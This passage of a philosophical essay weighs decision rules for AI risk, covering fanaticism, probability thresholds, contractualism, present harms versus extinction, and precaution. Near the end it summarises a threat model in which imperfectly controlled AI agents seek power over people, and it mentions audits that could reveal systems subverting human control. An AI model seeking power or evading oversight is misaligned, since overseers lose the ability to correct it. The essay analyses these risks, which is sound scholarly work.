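Beckstead and Thomas describe a paradox that poses a problem for both thresholds and ceilings. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. In their version the devil makes 50,000 offers, but 10,000 are enough to reduce your chance of getting any extra life to about 1 in 22,000.

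| Trades accepted | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent on its own, but after 10,000 of them you have swapped a guaranteed year of life for about a 1 in 22,000 chance of living past tonight.

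Beckstead and Thomas prove that everyone must accept one of three unattractive positions, whatever the goods and the exact numbers. You can accept the whole chain, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. You can be timid and refuse a trade somewhere, which means holding that no increase in the prize would make up for a slight fall in its probability. Or you can hold that every ticket is better than the one before although the last is not better than the first, which makes your preferences non-transitive. They may even run in a circle, in which case a trader could charge you for every step around it. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the third position to others.

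A person who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 is timid. She takes 11,507 of the devil's trades and refuses the next, although it differs from the others only in taking the probability below her threshold. By then her ticket has only about one chance in 100,000 of working, so the threshold has hardly protected her from long shots. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold would rule out all and only the objectionable gambles. Her preferences also become very strange near the threshold. She would prefer a chance of creating one life, at a probability just above the threshold, to a chance of creating 10^80 lives at a probability a few trillionths of a percent lower, and so below it.

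Someone who puts a ceiling on value is also timid, and may choose oddly even when the odds are ordinary. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life would bring you very near the ceiling, and you must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years add almost no value so close to the ceiling, so on this view you should choose the first toss to avoid risking an extra second of misery.

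### Inconsistent rankings and ancient Egypt

Wilkinson grants that an opponent might refuse one of the devil's trades and see little harm in doing so. He therefore also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either rank similar choices inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability.

A crude ceiling illustrates the inconsistency. Suppose an official counts lives saved fully up to one million and ignores any beyond that. She can save 10 people for certain or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million. The gamble is worth 1,000 lives to her, so she takes it. If every number of lives is multiplied by 1,000, she can save 10,000 people for certain or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a billion. Because of the ceiling, the gamble is still worth only 1,000 lives to her, so she saves the 10,000. Her ranking has reversed even though the odds and the proportions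 are the same in both choices.

She could avoid the reversal by using a threshold, but then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no benefit at the lower one, however large, beats even a trivial benefit at the higher one. To apply her rule near the threshold, she would have to estimate probabilities more precisely than anyone can.

A defender of ceilings can reply that her ceiling reflects caution about risk, not a judgement about what a life is worth. That is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but the coin tosses show that the caution has to be extreme.

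Wilkinson's other main objection concerns events that nobody can change. If the official judges each option by the total value in the world's whole history, and that total has a ceiling, her choice between AI programmes may depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. A happier past leaves less room below the ceiling, so everything she does now counts for less. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example about remote galaxies. They argue that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could not be trivial just because many wonderful things happened long ago and far away.

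Removing the ceiling does not fully solve this problem. Wilkinson uses a principle called stochastic dominance to show that mere uncertainty about the past can force a person to prefer a gamble she would otherwise reject. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

Suppose the official thinks that a tiny chance ε of a vast gain is no better than a sure gain of v. The sure gain lifts the world past a given level of total value only if the past has left it short of that level by no more than v. The gamble does so whenever it pays off and the past has left the world short by less than the vast gain. If her uncertainty about the past is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble is more likely than the sure gain to lift the world past every level, so by stochastic dominance she must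 prefer it. She must do so even though she already knows that if she spent years studying the ancient Indus Valley and removed the uncertainty, she would no longer think the gamble better, whatever she found.

The result holds only if our uncertainty is very spread out, and Wilkinson concedes that people may know too much about ancient Egypt for that. But he cites Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about how many planets have life is spread out enough, at least for probabilities down to about one in a billion. The loss-of-control programme's probability of one in a million is well within that range.

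### Fanaticism has paradoxes of its own

The argument from Egypt and the galaxies relies on separability, an attractive general rule that adding the same distant events to two options should never change which is better. Russell shows that separability contradicts stochastic dominance, at least if only the number of happy lives matters. His proof uses three versions of the St Petersburg game, with happy lives as prizes.

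In game W, a coin is flipped until it lands heads. The prize is 2 happy lives if this takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Games X and Y have the same odds, but each prize is one life smaller, at 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is plainly better than either X or Y. By separability, two copies of W in different galaxies must then be better than X in one galaxy and Y in the other.

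But suppose a bonus coin links the games. If it lands heads, X brings one life and Y brings twice W's prize minus one. If it lands tails, their prizes are swapped. Taken separately, X and Y still have the odds described, but together they always bring twice W's prize. Two copies of W bring the same total, so they would have to be better than themselves, which is impossible.

So the rule that distant events never matter cannot be true in every case, and fanatics cannot appeal to it as it stands. Russell finds that the principle behind the Indus Valley argument is also inconsistent with fanaticism. Restricted versions of both principles do support fanaticism when combined with stronger versions of the other assumptions. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks every remaining consistent position is very strange.

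Beckstead and Thomas add two problems for fanaticism. First, a fanatic must value some St Petersburg-style gambles more than any prize they could yield, so whatever she won, she would rather play again. Second, she must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a wonderful but finite utopia. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value instead, even as they grew more certain of failure.

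Being unsure which ethical theory is right may not prevent fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show that if someone treats uncertainty about ethics like any other uncertainty, and maximises expected utility across the theories she finds possible, even a little belief in a fanatical theory makes her preferences fanatical. They suggest this may be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty.

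### The whole risk, or the difference one programme makes

How much this matters for AI depends on what the threshold applies to. If it applies to the whole risk, the risk from AI is well above it. The 1% in the running example is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. Kosonen lists actual estimates for the coming century, all from 2022 or earlier. Toby Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human goals, the median expert in a 2018 survey gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and Greaves and MacAskill called 1 in 1,000 very conservative. Even 1 in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's threshold. Whether these estimates can be trusted is a separate question. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets, 1 in a million, would fall below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds.

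Kosonen concludes from this that discounting small probabilities does not defeat longtermism by making extinction ignorable. She also argues against two other ways it might defeat longtermism. The first is that it excludes remote possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds, without which the expected number of future people may be too small. The second is that a single person's chance of making any difference may fall below the threshold for discounting.

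A threshold would nonetheless change the public body's decision if it were applied to the chance of making a difference. The table applies a threshold of 1 in 100,000, assuming that every programme works only by making the harm less likely.

| Programme | Reduction in probability | Expected deaths prevented, threshold on the whole risk | Expected deaths prevented, threshold on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
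| Fraud | 9.5 percentage points | 950 | 950 |
| Surveillance | 1 percentage point | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss of control | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0 |
| Audit | 1.9 points, 0.4 points and 1 in 2 million | 6,190 | 2,190 |

When the threshold applies to the difference, the loss-of-control programme is excluded and surveillance ranks first. But this ranking depends on details that should not matter. Suppose the programme left the probability of disaster at 1% but guaranteed that 0.01% of humanity, or 800,000 people, would survive it. The programme would still prevent 8,000 expected deaths, but its chance of making a difference would now be 1%, well above the threshold, so it would rank first again.

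The threshold also gives absurd results when many people apply it. If 10,000 programmes like this one each removed 0.01% of the original risk and their effects added up, together they would remove all of it and prevent 80 million expected deaths. Yet each would count for nothing if assessed separately. If a ministry merged ten of them into one budget line, those ten would reach the threshold and count in full. The same arithmetic applies to increases in risk. If AI developers made 10,000 careless decisions, each adding one in a million to the risk, together they would add one percentage point.

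The effects may not simply add up. If each programme removed 0.01% of the remaining risk, 10,000 of them would remove about 63%, and if later programmes achieved much less than earlier ones, the total would be smaller still. The body is also buying only one programme and has no control over the other 9,999. But if 10,000 bodies each declined to buy one for that reason, the entire risk would remain, although none of them wanted it to.

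Tarsney proves a more general version of this point. He argues that real choices usually make a small difference to a probability, as when a voter slightly raises her candidate's chance of winning or a funder slightly lowers a risk that was neither zero nor certain. They almost never involve a tiny chance of rescuing a world that is otherwise certain to end. Anyone who objects to fanaticism should therefore be willing to ignore small differences in probability. He shows where that leads using four options whose value depends on which of three equally likely states of the world is real.

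| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Moving from A to B, from B to C or from C to D makes things slightly better in two states and much worse in one. With a million states instead of three, each move would bring an almost certain small gain and a one-in-a-million risk of a large loss. Someone who ignores risks that small would make every move and arrive at D, which is worse than A whatever happens, so her preferences would be circular.

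Tail discounting and bounded utility avoid the circle only because people who use them do not always ignore small differences. If the official uses tail discounting at 1 in 100,000, the loss-of-control programme would still be credited with preventing almost all of the 8,000 expected deaths, because it changes a probability of 1% and the official still counts most of that 1%.

Tarsney prefers to allow people to have no settled preference between a sure gain and a small shift in probability, rather than conclude that everyone must be a fanatic. Such a person could move from A to B and from B to C, provided she treated each choice as fixing her preferences from then on, but she would have to stop before D. He rejects the looser view that fully fanatical and fully anti-fanatical preferences are both rational, because the anti-fanatical ones lead to the circle. On his view, the body could turn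 down the loss-of-control programme this year, and perhaps for many years, without being irrational, but it could not adopt a rule of turning down all 10,000.

### When the objection applies to AI

The case for the loss-of-control programme in the running example does not depend on fanaticism. The mugger can offset any fall in probability by promising more, but a defender of the programme who counts only people now alive cannot claim that more than 8 billion lives are at stake. Her case therefore fails if the probability is below the break-even point of 0.625%.

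The programme will almost certainly make no difference, but the same is true of many ordinary precautions. Russell gives the example of Kayla, who has a slight cough and misses her mother's birthday in case she has Covid-19 and infects her grandfather. The cough is probably an allergy, in which case she disappoints her mother for nothing, but few people would call her a fanatic. The example shows that a sacrifice can be sensible even if it will probably be pointless. It does not show that the programme is worth its cost, because the chance that Kayla's precaution matters is much higher than one in a million.

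The objection is much stronger against arguments that reach the same conclusion however low the probability is. Tarsney quotes one from Bostrom, who estimates that a future civilisation could support at least 10^52 lives in digital form. Bostrom calculates that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. The conclusion would still hold by a wide margin if the reduction were a thousand times smaller.

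An AI programme can fall into this category even when AI itself is a serious risk. If the body's loss-of-control programme removed only a trillionth of the danger, it would prevent 0.00008 expected deaths among people now alive. Its supporters could defend it only by appealing to an enormous future population. An official could reject that appeal as fanatical and still have good reason to fund a programme that removes 0.01% of the danger.

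## Putting harms that are already happening first

An official may agree that a 1% chance of losing control of AI matters and still think that a public body should first help the people AI is harming today. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *AI and the falling sky*, arguing that dramatic talk of extinction draws attention away from algorithmic bias, chatbots' false statements, the displacement of creative workers, misinformation and threats to privacy. They cite Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, critics of the AI industry who want regulation to rest on science that "investigates real harms". In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues likewise prioritise the suffering that existing and upcoming technologies can cause over extinction by a rogue superintelligence, which they consider extremely unlikely.

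Jecker and colleagues would take extinction risk seriously alongside other concerns, and Richards and colleagues would continue some of the research on it but not treat it as a global priority. Both groups are therefore closer to giving present harms extra weight than absolute priority.

In the running example, fraud is the only risk that is clearly a present harm. The fraud programme prevents 950 expected deaths, compared with 8,000 for the loss-of-control programme, so it ranks first only if a death from a present harm counts more than 8.4 times as much as any other death. Surveillance might also count as a present harm, because governments already use early forms of it. If it does, any weight above 1.6 puts the surveillance programme ahead of the loss-of-control programme.

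### Harms on record

The Dutch tax authority used risk profiles created with AI systems and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. It demanded large repayments that pushed the families into poverty. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) cites this case and an algorithm that a health system used to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm measured need by past spending, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom institutions had spent less.

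Jecker and colleagues add some smaller cases. In 2023 an American federal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for submitting a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. In a preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on the patient's race or gender.

Nobody has to estimate the probability of harms like these, and investigators can name the institution responsible and often the victims. The total amount of harm is much harder to know. All of these cases date from 2023 or earlier, when fewer people used AI, so they are a poor guide to how much harm AI does now.

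### What wrongdoers owe their victims

The Dutch tax authority has a duty to compensate the families it harmed and end the practice, even if the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Similarly, a driver who injures a pedestrian can't fulfil his duty to that person by giving to a more effective charity. Expected harm doesn't account for such duties, because it measures how much harm a programme would prevent, regardless of who caused it.

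These critics also care about who is harmed. Jecker and colleagues want special attention for historically disadvantaged groups. Their example is Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access and the average household generates no digital data, so developers may train systems that don't account for its needs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar argument for the global South as a whole and criticises wealthy countries for trying to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Roytburg and Miller use the phrase "deferred justice" for the worry that equity will have to wait until speculative risks are gone.

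Some moral traditions also allow people to favour those close to them. Jecker and colleagues mention ubuntu, an African ethic of community, which on one reading permits some partiality towards people alive today.

These are strong reasons for whoever caused a harm to repair it, but they are less useful to a funder that did not. If the body belongs to the same government as the tax authority, that government should compensate the families before anyone ranks programmes. In the running example, however, criminals commit the fraud. The body has a duty to protect citizens from them, but it also has other duties of the same kind, such as protecting citizens from reckless AI developers.

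The victims of a future disaster would have claims of justice too. Jecker and colleagues observe that nobody wrongs people who never come to exist, but the 8 billion people in the running example are all alive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if governments and organisations added no new safeguards. The average estimate was above 10% for some risks, though catastrophic harm need not mean extinction. Nearly everyone harmed by 2030 would be someone alive today. A company that exposes people to such a risk without their consent arguably wrongs them already, like someone who throws a brick from a building without checking whether anybody is below.

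### How strong each person's complaint is

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, provides a different argument for putting present victims first. It holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A contractualist compares individuals' possible complaints against each option one person at a time, without adding them up.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) shows the appeal of this with the example of a train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but that will make the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. No passenger has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and nobody experiences the sum of their delays.

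Curran then imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research to help protect a country of 100 million people from a catastrophe that would kill everyone there. The research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million, preventing 50 expected deaths, five times as many as the treatment. But the treatment would almost certainly save each patient, while the research would lower each citizen's risk of death by only 1 in 2 million. If Arthur compares what each person stands to gain, one person against another, he must fund the treatment.

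This comparison is *ex ante*, meaning it compares each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Frick (2015) defends a version of it in *Contractualism and social risk*. He accepts, though, that contractualism is only part of morality, so other reasons could still favour the larger group.

Some philosophers who share these doubts about adding up complaints allow it when each complaint is serious enough to compete with the one on the other side. For example, they might save ten people from paralysis instead of one from death. Curran argues that tiny risks of death are not serious enough. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. Most people would say he must cross and help, even at a very small risk to his own life. Curran reasons that if he may not put that risk ahead of the child's likely death, complaints about such small risks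 should not count against a likely death at all.

In an *ex post* comparison, the complaints belong to whoever would actually die, even if nobody can name them beforehand. If each of the 100 million citizens ran a separate risk, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 of them, and their complaints would outnumber those of the ten patients. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or no one. The research would almost certainly save nobody, so Curran discounts each citizen's complaint by 99.99995%, and the patients again take priority.

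Curran aims this argument at longtermism and grants that future people can have complaints just as living people do. A person's complaint is weak because the programme barely changes their chances, whether they live now or in ten thousand years. The argument therefore supports work on present harms only if that work makes a large difference to particular people.

In the running example, this depends on how much anyone knows about the victims in advance. The table shows how much each programme lowers an exposed person's chance of dying.

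| Programme | Everyone on Earth equally exposed | Possible victims known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.12 in a million | 95,000 in a million |
| Surveillance | 0.63 in a million | 10,000 in a million |
| Loss of control | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

An *ex ante* contractualist should fund the loss-of-control programme if nobody can tell who the victims of fraud and surveillance will be, because that programme does the most for each person. But if everyone knows which 10,000 people fraud would kill, each of them has a complaint 95,000 times as strong as anyone's complaint about loss of control. Real fraud falls between these two cases, since criminals target some groups more than others.

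The *ex post* comparison favours the fraud programme in either case. Real fraud consists of many separate crimes, so a programme that prevented a tenth of them would almost certainly spare somebody from being defrauded.

### Prevention before there are victims

If a certain rescue always took priority over a small chance of saving many people, governments could hardly justify preparing for rare disasters. Curran considers this objection in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, using the case of a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can either protect the city, preventing 5,000 expected deaths, or pay to treat one dying man, Donald. Her argument implies that it should treat Donald, and she admits this is hard to accept.

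She offers two replies. One is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention. A government that protects enough cities from enough hazards can be nearly certain of saving people somewhere, and those people have strong complaints. But Curran objects that a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone would still lose to saving Donald under strict contractualism, though it seems well worth having. A useless scheme could also pass the test by joining a programme that was already justified.

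Her other reply is that success is unlikely for different reasons in the two cases. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives. Such a building may not be needed in a given year, but over a long enough period it probably will be. She argues that attempts to prevent catastrophes in the far future are unlikely to succeed because people have so little control over events that far away, and waiting longer would not make success more likely.

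Work on AI could be of either kind. A reliable way to shut down a dangerous system would resemble an earthquake-resistant building, since its designers could show that it worked before anyone needed it. The loss-of-control programme in the running example removes only 0.01% of the danger. Its chance of success is therefore low mainly because its effect is weak, and Curran's reply does not justify it.

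But weak programmes can add up, so the example of the 10,000 small programmes is a problem here, as it was for thresholds. If running each one meant giving up a sure rescue, a government that compared complaints separately each time would save 10,000 people and fail to prevent 80 million expected deaths. Harry's case may suggest a solution, because many people would excuse him from crossing if he ran a 1% chance of dying. A complaint about the whole risk may therefore be strong enough to count, even if a complaint about one programme's share of it is not.

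### Learning from results

Work on a present harm has the practical advantage that people can see whether it succeeds. If fraud would otherwise kill 10,000 people in separate incidents, the number of deaths would typically vary by about 100 through chance alone. A programme that prevented a tenth of the deaths would lower the number by 1,000, which would stand out unless fraud was changing quickly for other reasons. If the number did not fall, the body could change the programme or drop it. The loss-of-control programme lowers the probability of disaster from 1% to 0.9999%, and nobody could detect a difference that small from a record of events.

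Richards and colleagues argue that the further ahead we forecast, the faster the unknowns multiply, until plans based on the forecasts become impractical. Guessing how a superintelligence might manipulate people may be interesting, but they think it produces no concrete remedy. Teaching people to recognise scams and building tools against manipulation would help today and might help against more capable systems later.

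An expected-harm estimate can include the value of feedback. If learning from results raised the surveillance programme's effect from 5% of the harm to just over 8%, it would overtake the loss-of-control programme. The fraud programme would have to improve from 10% to more than 84% to do the same, which is much less plausible. Feedback is therefore a good reason to prefer work that can improve, but it does not automatically favour the most common harm.

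Researchers who study future risks can also get some feedback without waiting for a disaster. They can test whether current systems obey an instruction to stop, or whether auditors find a planted fault. Brauner and Chan note that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and think audits could also reveal attempts by future systems to subvert human control. Success on today's systems may not carry over to much more capable ones, so this feedback is weaker than a count of fraud victims. It is still better than none, and requiring actual victims as proof would rule out prevention.

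Richards and colleagues reply that people can safely wait, because extinction would require changes they would notice. To cause it, a superintelligent system would need either control over weapons of mass destruction or machines that could run the whole economy without people. Each step towards either would give people a chance to intervene. If this is right, the body could fund work on present harms now and move its money when the signs appeared. But warnings are useful only to governments that have remedies ready and are willing to use them. Brauner and Chan think that even twenty years would be little time to build the international institutions that advanced AI requires.

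### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

Many critics also claim that concern about extinction takes attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, name the computer scientist Timnit Gebru among them. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned in 2024 that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers.

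Richards and colleagues explain how this might happen. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Rules aimed at superintelligence may also hinder other goals. For example, limits on openly releasing AI models might prevent an uncontrollable system but make it harder to keep the industry transparent and competitive.

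*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), an earlier version of the analysis by Swoboda and colleagues, breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps that each need evidence. Critics must show that such talk caused the hype and investment they complain about, and that the hype and investment drew effort away from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it both attracted investment and made people worry about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of extinction could distract if it was very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not exist, and openly played down current harms.

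In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether headlines about existential risk distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

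Headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
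|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people care less about present harms. In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

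But participants rated each kind of risk on its own scale, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. A minister with one slot in the legislative timetable has to choose between them. Five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

Some evidence from 2023, the year of the open letters on AI risk, suggests that current harms continued to get attention from institutions and the public. The American executive order on AI that October addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the letters, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Several well-known critics, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years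 in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that month dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

These figures make it very unlikely that support for work on present harms collapsed. They cannot show whether that support would have grown faster without the debate about extinction, and they do not measure lobbying, how lawmakers divided their time, or which problems researchers chose.

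Roytburg and Miller provide the best available figures on research. Of the papers they labelled, 2,874 used only safety keywords and 2,959 used only ethics keywords, so neither field had displaced the other at the twelve conferences they covered. But three of those conferences specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy AI, and conference papers do not show what companies work on internally.

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that warnings about extinction helped AI companies escape regulation. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated such a warning in September 2023 and praised voluntary rules written by the companies, then pushed to weaken the AI Act months later. These events fit his explanation, but they would also fit ordinary commercial lobbying or fear of falling behind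 other countries.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence that individuals are not distracted from present harms. It leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that in these areas influential policy agendas can hide documented harms.

Campaigners also have reason to doubt that extinction dominates public concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They conclude that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public in a lasting way. Several of them work for campaigning organisations with an interest in finding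 effective messages, but their result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms.

Competition for attention would matter less if the same work reduced both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan think much of the work could do this, because present and future harms share causes such as competitive pressure, weak accountability and developers' inability to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. They therefore recommend independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power, and more funding for safety and for research on social effects. The audit programme in the running example reduces all three risks, but it prevents only 190 expected deaths from fraud, a fifth as many as the fraud programme would prevent for the same money.

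## Guarding against the worst case first

An official who doesn't trust any estimate of the chance of losing control of AI has little use for a method that multiplies severity by likelihood. She might instead ask how badly each choice could turn out, and guard against the worst. Environmental policy has a well-known version of this idea, the precautionary principle, which is roughly the view that people should act against serious harms before scientists have settled how likely they are.

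Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, trace the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea used it to regulate pollutants. They build on the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three parts in every version of the principle: a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy.

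Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government that does nothing for some other reason still complies. A stronger version, from the 1998 Wingspread conference, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established the causes and effects. Its supporters also wanted whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make a similar demand of AI companies, which would have to argue that a system is safe before they begin training it.

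Neither version can rank the four programmes in the running example. The weak one only keeps loss of control on the list, and the strong one requires action on all three risks when the body can afford only one programme.

### Maximin in the running example

Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does produce a ranking. Neither the fraud programme nor the surveillance programme stops AI from escaping control, so the worst outcome of funding either one is the death of all 8 billion people.

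The result for the other two programmes depends on how they work. Suppose the loss-of-control programme would help 0.01% of humanity survive a disaster. Its worst outcome would then leave 800,000 people alive, compared with 400,000 for the audit programme, so it would be the maximin choice. If the programmes only make the disaster less likely, the worst outcome is equally bad under all four, and they tie under maximin. The obvious tie-breaker is to choose the programme that makes the worst outcome least likely, which is again the loss-of-control programme.

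Either way, the body would make the same choice at any probability above zero. If the chance of losing control were one in a trillion, the programme would prevent less than a millionth of an expected death, and the body would still fund it instead of the surveillance programme, which would prevent 5,000. Even a fanatic would require a larger catastrophe to make up for a smaller probability, whereas a follower of maximin requires only that the catastrophe be possible.

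### When ignoring probabilities makes sense

Few people would use maximin for every decision, so its defenders limit it to special circumstances. In a 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted three conditions for using it from John Rawls. The decision-maker must not know the probabilities or must have good reason to distrust them, she must care little about the gains she would give up by being cautious, and the other options must have outcomes she could not accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic.

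AI comes fairly close to meeting the condition about probabilities. The estimates quoted earlier for existential catastrophe run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and the break-even probability of 0.625% lies between them. But even a range can be useful, because if every credible estimate were above 0.625%, the body could choose by expected harm without knowing which estimate was right. An official who accepts the table's figure of 1% does not meet the condition at all, because she has a probability and would be ignoring it.

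Some precautions require giving up much more than others. Giving up advanced AI altogether might mean giving up cures for diseases and much faster growth. Growiec and Prettner's planner hardly minds losing the growth if θ is 1.5, but minds a great deal if θ is 1. That planner also decides for humanity as a whole, whereas a person with an incurable disease could lose everything by waiting. The public body's choice is smaller, but by funding the loss-of-control programme it still gives up 5,000 expected lives that the surveillance programme would save, and it can't be said to care little about that gain.

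Extinction is an unacceptable outcome. But Rawls was considering choices where the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum, and the loss-of-control programme does not guarantee one, because it leaves 99.99% of the danger in place. A decision not to build dangerous systems would come closer to a guarantee if everyone kept to it. Gardiner's conditions therefore suit decisions about whether to build such systems much better than decisions about how to spend a small safety budget.

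The last requirement is that the threat be realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the precautionary principle accept this requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three steps by which the threat could arise, which they consider plausible but not certain. First, companies and governments will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents. Second, imperfectly controlled agents are probably easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and may still look attractive enough to use. Third, some of those agents will deliberately seek power over people. Richards and colleagues would say that much more has to go wrong before everyone dies. Still, the threat has an identifiable cause and many leading researchers in the field take it seriously, so it is realistic in the ordinary sense of the word.

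*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's whole approach, using examples from navigation to argue that precaution consists of many different practices that no single decision rule could capture. That may well be true of sailors, who can slow down, post a lookout and change course at the same time, but a body that has several programmes to consider and money for only one needs some way to choose between them.

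### How unlikely a catastrophe has to be

The philosopher Huw Price uses the worst case more modestly in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals on the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

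For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a stricter comparison, with commercial aviation. Airlines fly about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. He therefore thinks that people who want to set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof. His main target is the *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. He argues that its writers could not possibly have had the expertise to be sure enough.

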